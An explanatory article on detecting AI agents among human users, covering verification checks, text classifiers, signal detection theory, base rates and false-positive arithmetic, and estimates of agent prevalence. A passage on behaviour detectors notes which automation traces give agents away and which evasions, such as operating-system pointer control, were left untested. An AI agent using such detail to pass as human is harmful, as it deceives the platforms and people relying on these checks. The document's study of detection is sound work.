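# Base rates and false positives in detecting AI agents among human users

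## What does it mean to detect an AI agent among people?

Since October 2026, the social network X has asked some users to prove that they are human when its systems detect activity that looks automated. These users must provide a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID, Apple's face and fingerprint scans, as Hutchinson reported in *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (2026). Microsoft's search engine, Bing, has also asked some searchers to verify that they are human before it shows them any results, and Google does this a lot, according to Schwartz (2026) in *Microsoft Bing Also Asking To Verify You Are Human*.

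A detector behind each request tries to pick out AI agents among users who are mostly human. An AI agent here means software driven by an AI model that acts in a place meant for people, for example by browsing, posting or answering a survey. Bots existed before AI agents. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) sorts bots into simple programs that download a page's code, scripts that drive a real browser through fixed steps, and web agents, which take instructions in ordinary language and use a language model to work out what to click.

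Some agents, called declared agents, identify themselves with a label or with a cryptographic signature that a site can check against a public key. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) points out that a signature shows who sent a request but not whether an AI model was running, since a plain script can use the same credentials.

The site has to infer whether an undeclared user, session or text is AI. A flag is a detector's verdict that it is. A detector can wrongly flag a human (a false positive) or pass an AI as human (a missed agent). A false positive becomes a false accusation if somebody acts on it or makes it known, and a person bears a consequence as a result.

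### Sessions, accounts, texts and persons

Different detectors judge different things. Bing judges a session, which is one visit by one browser. X judges accounts, which have a history. A teacher checking an essay may have only the text. A site that allows one vote per person has to check that each voter is a real person who has not already enrolled. A verdict on a session, account, text or person does not carry over to the others.

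| Case | Session | Account | Text | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A student writes an essay and has a chatbot polish it | human | human | mixed | real |
| A man pastes a chatbot's replies into a forum by hand | human | human | AI | real |
| An agent buys shoes on its owner's instructions | AI | the owner's | none | real |
| An agent answers posts at night on an account whose owner writes by day | human by day, AI by night | mixed | mixed | real |

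A check that a real person exists would pass all four. A perfect text classifier and a perfect session detector would disagree about the pasted replies, because only the text classifier would flag them.

Sites' rules also treat these cases differently. In March 2026 Reddit announced checks on suspicious accounts under the heading "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)", as PPC Land reported. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the aim was to confirm that there is a person behind the account without learning who, according to TechSpot. But writing posts with AI does not break Reddit's own policies, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026), so the man who pastes in his replies would not break the sitewide rules. In July 2026 X removed 42,000 chatbot accounts in a campaign against automated replies, according to The News International's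 *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). That campaign could plausibly target the account with a night shift, even though it has a real owner.

### The definition decides what counts as an error

An agent that buys shoes may run on its owner's computer, and its traces come partly from the software and partly from the owner's prompts. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) treats this mixture as a separate problem from ordinary bot detection. Flagging the agent's session is correct if the shop wants to know whether a language model is choosing the clicks, but it is a false positive that loses the shop a sale if the aim is to keep out fake buyers. Xu and Li propose the reverse test for services built for agents, which would ask for evidence that a language model is taking part in order to keep out cheap scripts that submit junk. The main error to avoid on such a service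 is turning away a genuine agent.

Editing is the harder case because so many people use AI for it. Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025), in *EditLens*, cite an OpenAI study of over a million ChatGPT conversations, in which about two-thirds of the writing requests asked the model to change the user's own text. Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, tested twelve detectors, found that they often flagged even minimally polished writing, and asked whether such writing should count as AI. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) argues that a lightly polished article is still its author's work and that flagging it is a false accusation.

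*'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues, 2026) separates a text's history (which words came from a human, from an AI, or from both) from the rule that turns the history into a label. One rule labels a document AI when the share of AI-written words reaches a set threshold. A document with 30% AI-written words is then labeled AI if the threshold is 25% and human if it is 50%. Other rules work sentence by sentence, or consider what the AI passages contain or what the writer asked the model to do.

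Error rates depend heavily on whether AI-polished writing counts as AI. Suppose a class hands in 100 essays: 60 that students wrote unaided, 30 that students wrote and then polished with AI, and 10 that AI generated. A classifier flags all 10 generated essays and 20 of the polished ones. If the school allows polishing, the classifier has caught every AI essay but wrongly flagged 20 of the 90 human ones, or 22%. If the school forbids polishing, none of the flags are false positives, but the classifier has missed 10 of the 40 AI essays.

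Thai and colleagues ran this comparison on real detectors, resetting each detector's cut-off for each definition. Pangram, a commercial classifier from the company where three of the four researchers work, was right on 80.7% of texts when AI-edited writing counted as AI and on 92.3% when it counted as human. Fast-DetectGPT, an academic method, was right on 69.1% and 90.6% respectively.

AI-edited text does not seem to fall on a line between human and AI-generated writing, where one could simply choose a cutoff. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) compared 45,000 human and AI-generated texts with 273,420 that AI had edited. Generated text scored higher than human text on both lexical diversity (the variety of its words) and entropy (how evenly it uses them). Editing raised diversity only a little, and it lowered entropy.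 The features a detector learns from generated text are therefore the wrong ones for detecting edited text. Some newer tools, such as *MixDetect* (2026), instead try to measure how much a text was edited.

### Three kinds of detector

Behaviour and account detectors use signals that a site can record, such as a visitor's network address, the encryption options the browser offers when it connects, the installed fonts, the path of the mouse, the length of each click and the speed of posting. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four detectors to distinguish humans from ordinary bots, then tested them on 1,025 sessions in which the AI model Claude controlled a Chrome browser. Three detectors each classified between 30% and 39% of the agent sessions as human, and the fourth classified none as human. When the researchers added "agent" as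 a third category, detectors caught every agent session, even those that replayed recorded human mouse movements. The agents were detectable because the browser-automation software produces clicks without the stream of pointer movements that a physical mouse sends first. The missing movements are a by-product of automation and don't show whether an AI model is controlling the browser. The study did not test agents that move the pointer through the operating system, which would not leave the same trace.

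Text classifiers use only the words themselves. Shan and colleagues describe two main designs. One needs no special training and runs the text through a language model to compute statistics such as how predictable each word is. The other trains a classifier on labelled examples of human and AI writing. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) notes that both usually score the text and draw a line between the human and AI distributions. It argues that human writing is too varied to form one group, so a classifier may mistake a person with an unfamiliar style for an AI.

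Proof of personhood puts the burden on users to show that they are real people. X's selfie video is a liveness check, which *Explaining liveness detection* (Rijo, 2026) defines as a test of whether a face, finger or voice belongs to a living person at the sensor rather than, say, to a photograph. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) proposes something more durable, a digital credential that an issuer gives each person at most once, perhaps after they appear in person. The holder can show it to a website without revealing their identity. The paper argues that AI cannot pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography, and the scheme relies on both limits. Neither a credential nor a selfie shows who writes the posts afterwards. A site can also chain these methods, as X does when a behaviour flag triggers a liveness check.

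### Four outcomes

If a case is either an AI agent or a human, a verdict of "AI" or "human" has four possible outcomes, whatever the evidence. Suppose a developer tests a detector on 100 agents and 100 people, and it flags 90 of the agents and 1 of the people.

| | Detector flags | Detector passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 AI agents | 90 correct flags | 10 missed agents |
| 100 people | 1 false positive | 99 correct passes |

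Sensitivity (*s*) is the share of AI agents that the detector flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate (*f*) is the share of humans that it flags, here 1 out of 100, or 1%. A test on 100 people gives only a rough estimate of this rate, because a single flag is compatible with true rates from well under 0.1% to about 5%. Each rate comes from one row of the table, so neither depends on how many agents and people the developer included. The share of flags that are correct, here 90 of 91, does depend on those numbers and falls steeply when AI agents are rare.

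A detector's sensitivity means little without its false positive rate. Choudhary and colleagues found that one of their measurements, used alone, flagged every agent but also flagged every human.

### Scores, thresholds and d′

Most detectors compute a score and flag whatever lies above a threshold. Signal detection theory models the scores as two distributions, one for humans and one for AI agents, with the agents' scores higher on average. The distributions overlap because some people behave or write more like machines than others do. The false positive rate is the share of humans who score above the threshold, and the sensitivity is the share of agents who do.

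The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is called d′ (read "d-prime"). In Shan and colleagues' data, the AI-generated texts averaged one standard deviation above the human ones on entropy and two on lexical diversity. If the hills are equally wide, d′ is therefore about 1 for entropy and about 2 for lexical diversity. The detector in the table of outcomes is much better, with a d′ of about 3.6 if its hills are bell-shaped and equally wide. In that case, the line that 1% of people score above is 2.33 standard deviations above the human average, and the agents' average must be another 1.28 above the line for 90% of agents to score above it.

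The same assumptions show what each detector would catch at different settings of the threshold:

| False positive rate | Sensitivity at d′ = 1 | at d′ = 2 | at d′ = 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39% | 76% | 99% |
| 1% | 9% | 37% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 14% | 69% |

The threshold rises down each column, so fewer people are flagged and more agents go undetected. The best threshold depends on what happens after a user is flagged. The detector improves across each row, and only a better detector can reduce both errors at once.

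A detector's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots its sensitivity against its false positive rate at every possible threshold. The curve runs from the corner where the detector flags nobody to the corner where it flags everybody. It follows the straight diagonal between them if the detector is useless, and bends further towards the corner where every agent and no human is flagged as the detector improves. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen agent scores higher than a randomly chosen human. This is 0.5 for random guessing, 0.76 at d′ = 1 and 0.92 at d′ = 2. The one-measurement detector that flagged everyone had an area of 0.50.

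Real scores often do not follow a bell curve. Thai and colleagues found that Pangram's scores cluster near 0 and 1, and they had to set its threshold at 0.001 to count edited text as AI and at 0.998 to count it as human. The ROC curve still works in such cases, but d′ becomes an approximation.

The value of d′ depends on the AI model being detected as well as on the detector. Shan and colleagues combined 14 measurements of style and classified over 90% of texts correctly in nearly all their comparisons, which corresponds to a d′ of at least 2.6 on equal numbers of human and AI texts. When the AI texts came from GPT-OSS 120B, the same method classified 79% correctly, a d′ of about 1.6. The kinds of human writing were the same, but this model wrote more like people do.

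## How likely is a flagged user to be an AI?

When the developer in the last example tested 100 agents and 100 people, 90 of the detector's 91 flags were correct. If a platform runs the same detector on its own users and most of them are people, a smaller proportion of the flags will be correct. How much smaller depends on the base rate (π), the share of those tested who are AI.

### Counting the flags

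Suppose 1% of a platform's million accounts are AI agents, so there are 10,000 agents and 990,000 people. The detector flags 90% of the agents, or 9,000, and 1% of the people, or 9,900. Of these 18,900 flags, about 48% are correct. The detector works as well as it did in the developer's test, but there are now 99 people for every agent, so the 1% of people it flags outnumber the 90% of agents it flags.

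The share of flags that are correct is the positive predictive value. The same count with letters gives a formula for it. Among *N* accounts there are *N*π agents and *N*(1 − π) people. The detector flags *sN*π of the agents and *fN*(1 − π) of the people. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags cancels *N*:

positive predictive value = *s*π / (*s*π + *f*(1 − π))

If only 0.1% of the accounts are agents, the detector flags 900 agents and 9,990 people, and 8% of its flags are correct. A better detector might catch just as many agents with a false positive rate of 0.01%. It would flag about 100 people at either base rate, and 99% of its flags would be correct at the higher one and 90% at the lower. The table gives the share of correct flags for a detector that catches 90% of agents:

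| Base rate | *f* = 1% | *f* = 0.1% | *f* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 10% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 48% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 8% | 47% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |

If agents and false positives both become ten times rarer, the probability that a flagged user is an AI stays about the same, so similar figures recur along the table's diagonals.

A flag that is right 48% of the time is still informative, since an account picked at random has only a 1% chance of being an agent. But a detector's score may be good enough to decide what to review first and still be "far too weak for a public accusation" (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026, *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*).

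### The odds form and the break-even point

The same sum is easier to do in odds. Before anyone runs the detector, the odds that an account is an agent are 10,000 to 990,000, or 1 to 99. Among flagged accounts they are 9,000 to 9,900, or 10 to 11. In letters, the flagged agents and the flagged people stand in the ratio *s*π to *f*(1 − π), so:

odds after the flag = odds before × *s*/*f*

The ratio *s*/*f* is the likelihood ratio of a flag, which is how many times more likely an AI is to be flagged than a human is. Here it is 90, and 90 times 1/99 gives 10/11 again.

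When the base-rate odds equal *f*/*s*, the odds after a flag are 1 to 1, so half of all flags are wrong. For this detector, the break-even odds are 1 to 90, or one agent in 91 accounts. If agents are rarer than that, most flags fall on people. With a false positive rate of 0.01%, the break-even point moves to one agent in about 9,000 accounts. As a rough rule, most flags are wrong if the share of accounts that are agents is lower than the false positive rate.

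If the platform wants 19 in 20 flags to be correct at a base rate of 1%, its detector needs a likelihood ratio of 19 × 99, or 1,881. A detector that catches 90% of agents would then have to flag fewer than about one in 2,100 human users. To show this with 95% confidence, a developer would have to test the detector on about 6,300 human users without a single false positive.

Improving sensitivity hardly helps, because it cannot go above 100%. If the original detector caught every agent, the share of flags that are correct would rise only from 48% to 50%. Halving its false positive rate would raise the share to 65%.

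Other kinds of prediction have this problem too. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) applies the same calculation to COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its predictions of violent reoffending have a likelihood ratio of about 4.3. In the Florida data, where 17.3% of defendants reoffended violently, this means that 47% of the predictions are correct. At a base rate of 2%, which is more typical of defendants awaiting trial, 8% would be correct.

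### Why a half-and-half test says little about use in the field

Developers often test a detector on equal numbers of human and AI cases, which makes almost any decent detector look trustworthy. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) considers a text classifier that catches 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. When half the essays are AI-generated, 95% of its flags are correct, but when 1% are AI-generated, only 16% of its flags are correct.

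A usable setting and a useless one can also have the same overall accuracy on such a set. The detector in our example is right on 94.5% of cases in a half-and-half test. If the developer loosens its threshold until it catches 99% of agents and flags 10% of people, it is still right on 94.5%. On the million accounts, however, the original setting wrongly flags 9,900 people and the looser one 99,000, and the share of flags that are correct drops from 48% to 9%. A percentage point of sensitivity and a percentage point of false positives count equally in the balanced test, but on the platform the first is 100 agents and the second is 9,900 people.

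Measuring accuracy in the field doesn't fix this, because a detector that never flags anybody would classify 99% of the accounts correctly, slightly more than the strict setting does.

A balanced test can still show which tool is better. At any given base rate, the tool with the higher likelihood ratio has the higher share of correct flags, so a ranking by that ratio also holds outside the test. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for language models that check citations, makes this point but also calculates that if 2% of citations are bad, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flags are false alarms.

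Many text classifiers show a percentage instead of a bare flag, and teachers can easily misread it. Schnell points out that "98% AI-generated" may refer to something like the estimated share of sentences that look AI-written, rather than the probability that the student used AI. Even a real probability holds only for the mix of texts on which the developer calibrated it. If half of those texts were AI-generated, a score of 98% is 49 times as likely for an AI-generated essay as for a human-written one. The chance that an essay with this score is AI-generated is then 84% in a class where 10% of essays are AI-generated, and 33% in a class where 1% are.

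### Intruders and spies

Security researchers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a small computer network that writes a million log records a day. It assumes two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million. If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged one innocent record in 100,000, 66% of its alarms would be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms would still be real. But if it wrongly flagged one innocent record in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real, even if it caught every intrusion.

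Axelsson concluded that such a system is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions. In the published tests he reviewed, a few detectors came close to the required false alarm rate, but several had rates ten to a thousand times too high. He also doubted that people would tolerate the false alarms. Research on operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. At a base rate of 1%, roughly half of our detector's warnings are false.

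*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly because so many are false, while ignoring the signals makes the detector pointless. The base-rate fallacy also persisted after Axelsson warned about it. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) surveyed 49 authors of security papers about common errors in their field, and 77% agreed that the fallacy occurs frequently.

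The other classic case is the lie detector. The US Department of Energy used polygraph tests to screen employees at its laboratories, and the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) asked what such screening could achieve. The committee imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test with an area under the ROC curve of 0.90 (a d′ of about 1.8). It judged this to be better than real polygraphs were likely to manage. The results at two thresholds were:

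| Threshold | Spies who fail the test | Loyal employees who fail | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Set to spare loyal employees | 2 of 10 | 39 | 5% |

At the stricter threshold, the test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. The committee called this an unacceptable choice. It advised any agency that used the polygraph to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for action against an employee. It noted that doctors also screen for rare diseases with imperfect tests, but they can usually follow up with a more accurate test, which agencies using the polygraph did not have.

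An AI detector may tell AIs from humans much better than a polygraph tells liars from truthful people, and its operators would then face a milder version of the same choice.

### People neglect base rates

Most people get these problems wrong even when given all the numbers. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave eight medical problems to 30 physicians and 56 students. Each problem stated how common a disease was and how often the test was wrong, and asked how likely a patient with a positive result was to be ill. Between 65% and 93% of participants answered each problem wrongly. On the hardest one, 74% gave a wrong answer and rated their certainty above the lowest point on the scale. The physicians did not do significantly better than the students.

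People often mistake a test's sensitivity for the probability that a flagged user is an AI. For example, a teacher might read that our detector catches 90% of AI essays and conclude that a flagged essay is 90% likely to be AI-written.

The wording of a problem has some effect on how many people solve it. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese, 2025) tested 329 medical and psychology students on the same problem, written both as counts of people and as odds with a likelihood ratio. With counts, 36% got it right, compared with 22% with odds. When the patient had tested positive twice, 5% got it right with counts and 11% with odds. Counts therefore seem better for explaining a single flag, and odds may be better for combining several pieces of evidence, though most people failed with both.

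There is some doubt about how general base-rate neglect is. Stengard, Juslin and colleagues (2022), in *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect*, observe that almost all the evidence comes from problems with very low base rates, high hit rates and few false alarms. A platform looking for rare agents with a good detector faces the same conditions, so the evidence is strongest for the case that matters here, although the participants were reading medical tests rather than AI scores.

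### Testing the same person again and again

A false positive rate applies to a single test, but schools and platforms test the same people repeatedly. Suppose a student writes 40 essays without AI, and a classifier wrongly flags 1% of human essays. If the results are independent, the chance that the classifier flags this student at least once is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%. For *n* tests with a false positive rate of *f*, the chance is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Over the same 40 essays, it would be 4% with a false positive rate of 0.1%, and 0.4% with a rate of 0.01%.

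A student who had AI write all 40 essays would almost certainly be flagged at least once, but so would a third of honest students. The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 3, which makes "flagged at least once" much weaker evidence than a flag on one chosen essay.

Platforms can test far more often than schools. If a platform scores every account daily and wrongly flags 0.01% of people each day, and the errors are independent, it would wrongly flag 3.6% of people at least once in a year, or about 35,000 of the 990,000 in our example. A false positive rate therefore means little unless we know whether it is per essay, per day or per person.

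Checking many signals at once has a similar effect. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) describes a hypothetical system that monitors 1,000 indicators, where an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one. In a city of a million innocent people, nobody would match 15 indicators chosen in advance, but a system that flags anyone who matches at least 15 of the 1,000 would flag about 226 people.

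The 33% figure assumes that a student's essays are independent, but they probably aren't, because writers keep their vocabulary and habits from one essay to the next. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, therefore gives each student a separate false positive rate. In his illustration, a tenth of students happen to write very much like an AI, so any text-only detector that catches 80% of AI essays must flag at least 75% of those students' essays.

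In a milder example, suppose the classifier wrongly flags 9.1% of essays by one student in ten and 0.1% of essays by everyone else. The average false positive rate is still 1%, so the expected number of false flags over 40 essays is still 0.4 per student. But the share of students with at least one false flag falls from 33% to 13%. Among the tenth with the higher rate, 98% of students get at least one, and the average is between three and four. Only 4% of the other students get any.

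When errors are dependent, fewer innocent people get flagged, but the same ones get flagged repeatedly. If errors were independent, an honest student with one flag would have a 1% chance of another on the next essay. In this example the chance is 8%, because a student with one false flag probably belongs to the tenth of students whom the detector wrongly flags most often. A school that treats a second flag as independent evidence will therefore give it too much weight.

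How strong is the dependence in real writing? Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, have data that bear on this. Applicants to a US master's program each submitted five essays, and those from 2020 predate ChatGPT, so the researchers count every flag on them as false. On its loosest setting the commercial classifier GPTZero flagged 1.4% of the 2020 essays and 6.4% of the applicants. Independent errors would have given about 6.8%. That looks like very little dependence, but five essays are too few to tell. With the unlucky tenth in the example above, 4.2% of students would have a flag after five essays, against 4.9% under independence, and the large gap appears only later. (How often such classifiers err in general is a matter for a later section.)

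### What if investigators test only suspects?

The calculations so far are for a school or platform that tests everybody. An investigator may object that only suspects get tested, and that the base rate among them is much higher. The National Research Council similarly distinguished screening a whole workforce from questioning people about a specific incident.

The objection is right when there is good independent evidence for the suspicion. Suppose a teacher runs the classifier only on essays that cite nonexistent books, and one in three such essays is AI-generated. The odds that an essay is AI-generated are 1 to 2 before the test. The classifier's likelihood ratio of 90 raises them to 45 to 1, so 98% of flags are correct. With this classifier, 95% of flags will be correct as long as at least 17% of the suspected essays are AI-generated.

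A hunch about style is weaker evidence. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had classed as AI-generated. Of the essays that the officers thought were probably AI-generated, GPTZero had classed 68% the same way, so the officers' suspicion had a likelihood ratio of about 2. If 1% of all essays were AI-generated, suspicion this reliable would raise the base rate to 2% among the suspected essays, and the share of flags that are correct would rise from 48% to 66%.

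Even this estimate is optimistic, because it multiplies the two likelihood ratios as if they were independent. If a teacher becomes suspicious because the prose is smooth and predictable, and the classifier responds to the same qualities, then multiplying the ratios partly counts the same evidence twice. The honest students who come under suspicion may also be the ones whose writing the classifier tends to get wrong.

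Detectors are often run on people without any prior suspicion. Michigan Public's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025) describes a high school teacher near Cleveland who puts all student essays through GPTZero. If the score is above 50%, he checks the revision history to see how long the student spent writing. Because he screens every essay, the relevant base rate is the share of AI-written essays in the whole class. Similarly, for a behaviour detector that monitors every visitor to a site, it is the share of AI agents among all visitors.

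The base rate may be high even among users nobody suspects. In the 2025 admissions cycle, GPTZero classed 29% of the essays in Isley and colleagues' data as primarily AI-generated. At that base rate, 97% of our detector's flags would be correct, but an honest applicant would still have a 1% chance of a false flag per essay. If half of the million accounts were agents, 99% of the flags would be correct, and the detector would still wrongly flag 5,000 people.

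## How common are AI agents among users, and how is that measured?

Bots made 57.5% of requests on the web in June 2026, according to *‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments* (Tyson, 2026). This figure should not be used as the share of users who are AI agents, because it counts requests and most of the bots behind it are not AI agents. If 57.5% of a site's users were AI agents, more than 99% of the flags from the detector in the last section would be correct.

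### Requests are not users

The figure comes from Cloudflare, a company whose network handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web and labels each request as human or automated. The figure covers only requests for HTML, the basic text of a web page, as Digital Applied (2026) points out. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) used Cloudflare's data on requests of every kind and found that bots made 35.5% of them between July and September 2026. This share is probably lower because people's browsers also load a page's images and scripts, which many crawlers skip. Imperva, a security company, reports that bots made up 53% of traffic in 2025, but it measures the sites and apps it defends, where automated abuse is concentrated.

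The share of requests made by bots also varies by country. In June 2026 bots made 77% of the requests from Singapore, which has many data centres, and 12% of those from Mexico.

Few of these bots act on anybody's behalf. Cloudflare found that AI bots made an average of 4.2% of requests in its HTML traffic in 2025, slightly less than Google's crawler alone. Most AI bots were collecting text to train models. The category closest to an AI agent is "user action", in which a chatbot opens a page because somebody asked it a question. TechnologyChecker reports that this made up 3.7% of AI crawling in the third quarter of 2026. That category may miss agents that drive an ordinary browser on their owner's laptop, because Cloudflare may mistake them for people. In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a post on Cloudflare's blog, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear nevertheless describe "agent traffic"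 as having crossed the 50% mark.

Even if every bot were an agent, the share of requests would exaggerate the share of users. A person shopping for a camera might visit five websites and an agent a thousand times as many, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said in remarks that MediaPost's *AI Threatens Ad Quality, Rewrites The Internet* reported. To convert one share into the other, divide the odds by the number of requests an agent makes for each request by a person. The odds that a request is automated are 57.5 to 42.5, or 1.35 to 1. If agents make 1,000 times as many requests as people, there is one agent for every 740 people, and agents are 0.14% of users. If they make only 20 times as many, they are 6% of users. Twenty is roughly the number of searches that one question to a research agent sets off, according to Sandi Besen of IBM Research in IBM's *The web’s top user?*

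### Fake accounts on social platforms

Social media companies publish the share of their users that are fake accounts, but not the share that are AI agents. In its *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly filing with the US securities regulator, Meta estimates that under 5% of daily active people across Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp consisted solely of "violating" accounts in the last quarter of 2025. Meta defines these as accounts that somebody intends to use in breach of its terms, including bots and spam. Its staff review a limited sample of accounts and judge which look inauthentic. They can see less on WhatsApp, where messages are encrypted. Meta attributes a rise in the estimate that quarter to a change in its method.

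Meta (2026) estimated that fake accounts made up 4% of Facebook's daily active people in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth.

An AI agent may or may not count as fake under this definition. An agent that posts on its owner's genuine account does not count, although a scammer's fake account does even if the scammer types every message by hand. Meta also leaves out anyone who has at least one legitimate active account, however many bots that person runs. The share of AI agents on Facebook could therefore be well below 5% or above it.

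### Why removals are not a base rate

Reddit removes an average of 100,000 bot accounts a day and has about 121 million daily users, according to PPC Land. These figures aren't enough to work out how many bots are active on Reddit at a given moment, because that also depends on how long each one lasts. If accounts arrive and disappear at a steady rate, the number present equals the daily removals multiplied by the average lifetime in days. If Reddit's bots last ten minutes, about 700 are present at any time. If they last 30 days, there are 3 million, or about 2.5% of daily users. Reddit says it often removes bots before anyone sees their posts, which suggests short lifetimes. The removal count also leaves out bots that Reddit never catches and includes any people it removes by mistake.

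The number of fake accounts a platform removes can far exceed the number among its active users. In early 2019 Facebook reported removing 2.2 billion fake accounts, nearly as many as its active users, yet it estimated that only 5% of those users were fake. Fortune (2019) explained that Facebook was catching most fakes within minutes of their signing up. Lisboeta News' *Social network X suspends 800 million accounts in 2024 related to manipulation* (2026) reports that X has about 300 million monthly users. Dividing the suspensions by the users gives 267%, which cannot be a base rate. PPC Land reported that VAB, an advertising trade group, divided Facebook's 3.5 billion bans in 2025 by the world's population and got 43%, but that is not a share of any group of users.

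Removals do not reliably rise and fall with the base rate. Social Media Today reported that Meta was removing fewer fake accounts even though its estimate of their share had risen from 3% to 4%. Removals can fall because fewer fakes are arriving or because the company is catching fewer of them.

### Survey panels

The best measurements come from online research panels, which pay people to answer surveys. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) studied workers on one such panel, Prolific, in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They got very different figures depending on what they counted.

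The researchers first surveyed 2,500 workers. Of those they asked directly, 11% said they had used AI to help with a Prolific study at least once. The others saw lists of statements and reported only how many were true, so nobody had to admit to using AI. Some lists included a statement about using AI, and the difference in average count between lists with and without it implied that 14% had done so. The researchers then obtained the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched the two by time. Of these workers, 68% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once. But the workers had used it for only 7,100 of their 712,930 submissions, or 1.0%.

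These workers had made about 1,750 submissions each, so even rare use would show up in most of their histories. The 21 heaviest users accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, and without them the rate would have been 0.4%. The base rate for a detector that checks single submissions is 1%, and using 68% would be badly misleading.

The study could understate or overstate how much AI help workers get. Three-quarters of the workers also used another AI service more than once a month, and the researchers did not see those histories, so they may have missed some help. But weekly ChatGPT users probably get more help than the average worker.

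To look for AI agents that complete whole surveys, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and checked whether each was answering from an automated environment. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), they report detecting automation in 11–16% of respondents on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and in at most 1% on every other platform. The automated respondents on MTurk behaved more like traditional bots than like agents with a language model. Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool, as Retraction Watch noted in *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). The researchers thus had an interest in a low figure for Prolific, though Sehgal and colleagues, who declare no competing interests, also found little AI use there.

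Rates of AI-assisted answers can be much higher in particular surveys. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a series of surveys with 250 participants and found rates from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on MTurk. None of the 250 used a browser agent, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%. In *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, Lin (2026) states that close to a third of workers report using a language model in crowd work that involves a lot of writing.

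### Essays

For applicants' writing, the clearest figure is the 29% from the master's program in the last section. It is a share of essays, and essays are what a detector classifies. A survey that asks students whether they have ever used AI would overstate the share of AI essays, just as the same question overstated the share of AI submissions on Prolific. A school could get a better figure by running a classifier on a whole year's coursework and correcting the count for the classifier's errors. To learn how often the classifier flags human writing, the school could run it on coursework from before ChatGPT.

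### Correcting a count for the detector's errors

The share of cases that a detector flags (*a*) is not the base rate, because it includes false positives and leaves out missed agents. In the notation of the last section:

*a* = *s*π + *f*(1 − π) = *f* + (*s* − *f*)π

Subtracting *f* and dividing by *s* − *f* gives the base rate:

π = (*a* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after the two researchers who proposed it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose a platform's detector flags 3% of accounts and catches 90% of agents. The answer depends on the false positive rate:

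| False positive rate | Estimated base rate | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.3% | 100% |
| 1% | 2.2% | 67% |
| 2% | 1.1% | 34% |
| 3% | 0% | 0% |

The platform's observed figure is 3% in every row. A change of one percentage point in *f* can halve the estimate or reduce it to zero.

Errors in sensitivity matter much less. If *f* is 1%, lowering *s* from 90% to 70% raises the estimate only from 2.2% to 2.9%. In general, a small error in *f* shifts the estimate by (1 − π)/(*s* − *f*) times the error, and a small error in *s* shifts it by π/(*s* − *f*) times the error. At a base rate of 1%, an error in *f* shifts the estimate 99 times as much as an equal error in *s*.

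Suppose the platform tests its detector on 1,000 people and the detector flags ten of them. The measured false positive rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 0.5% and 1.8%. The base rate could then be anywhere from 1.3% to 2.8%, even if the sensitivity is known exactly and the 1,000 people resemble the platform's users.

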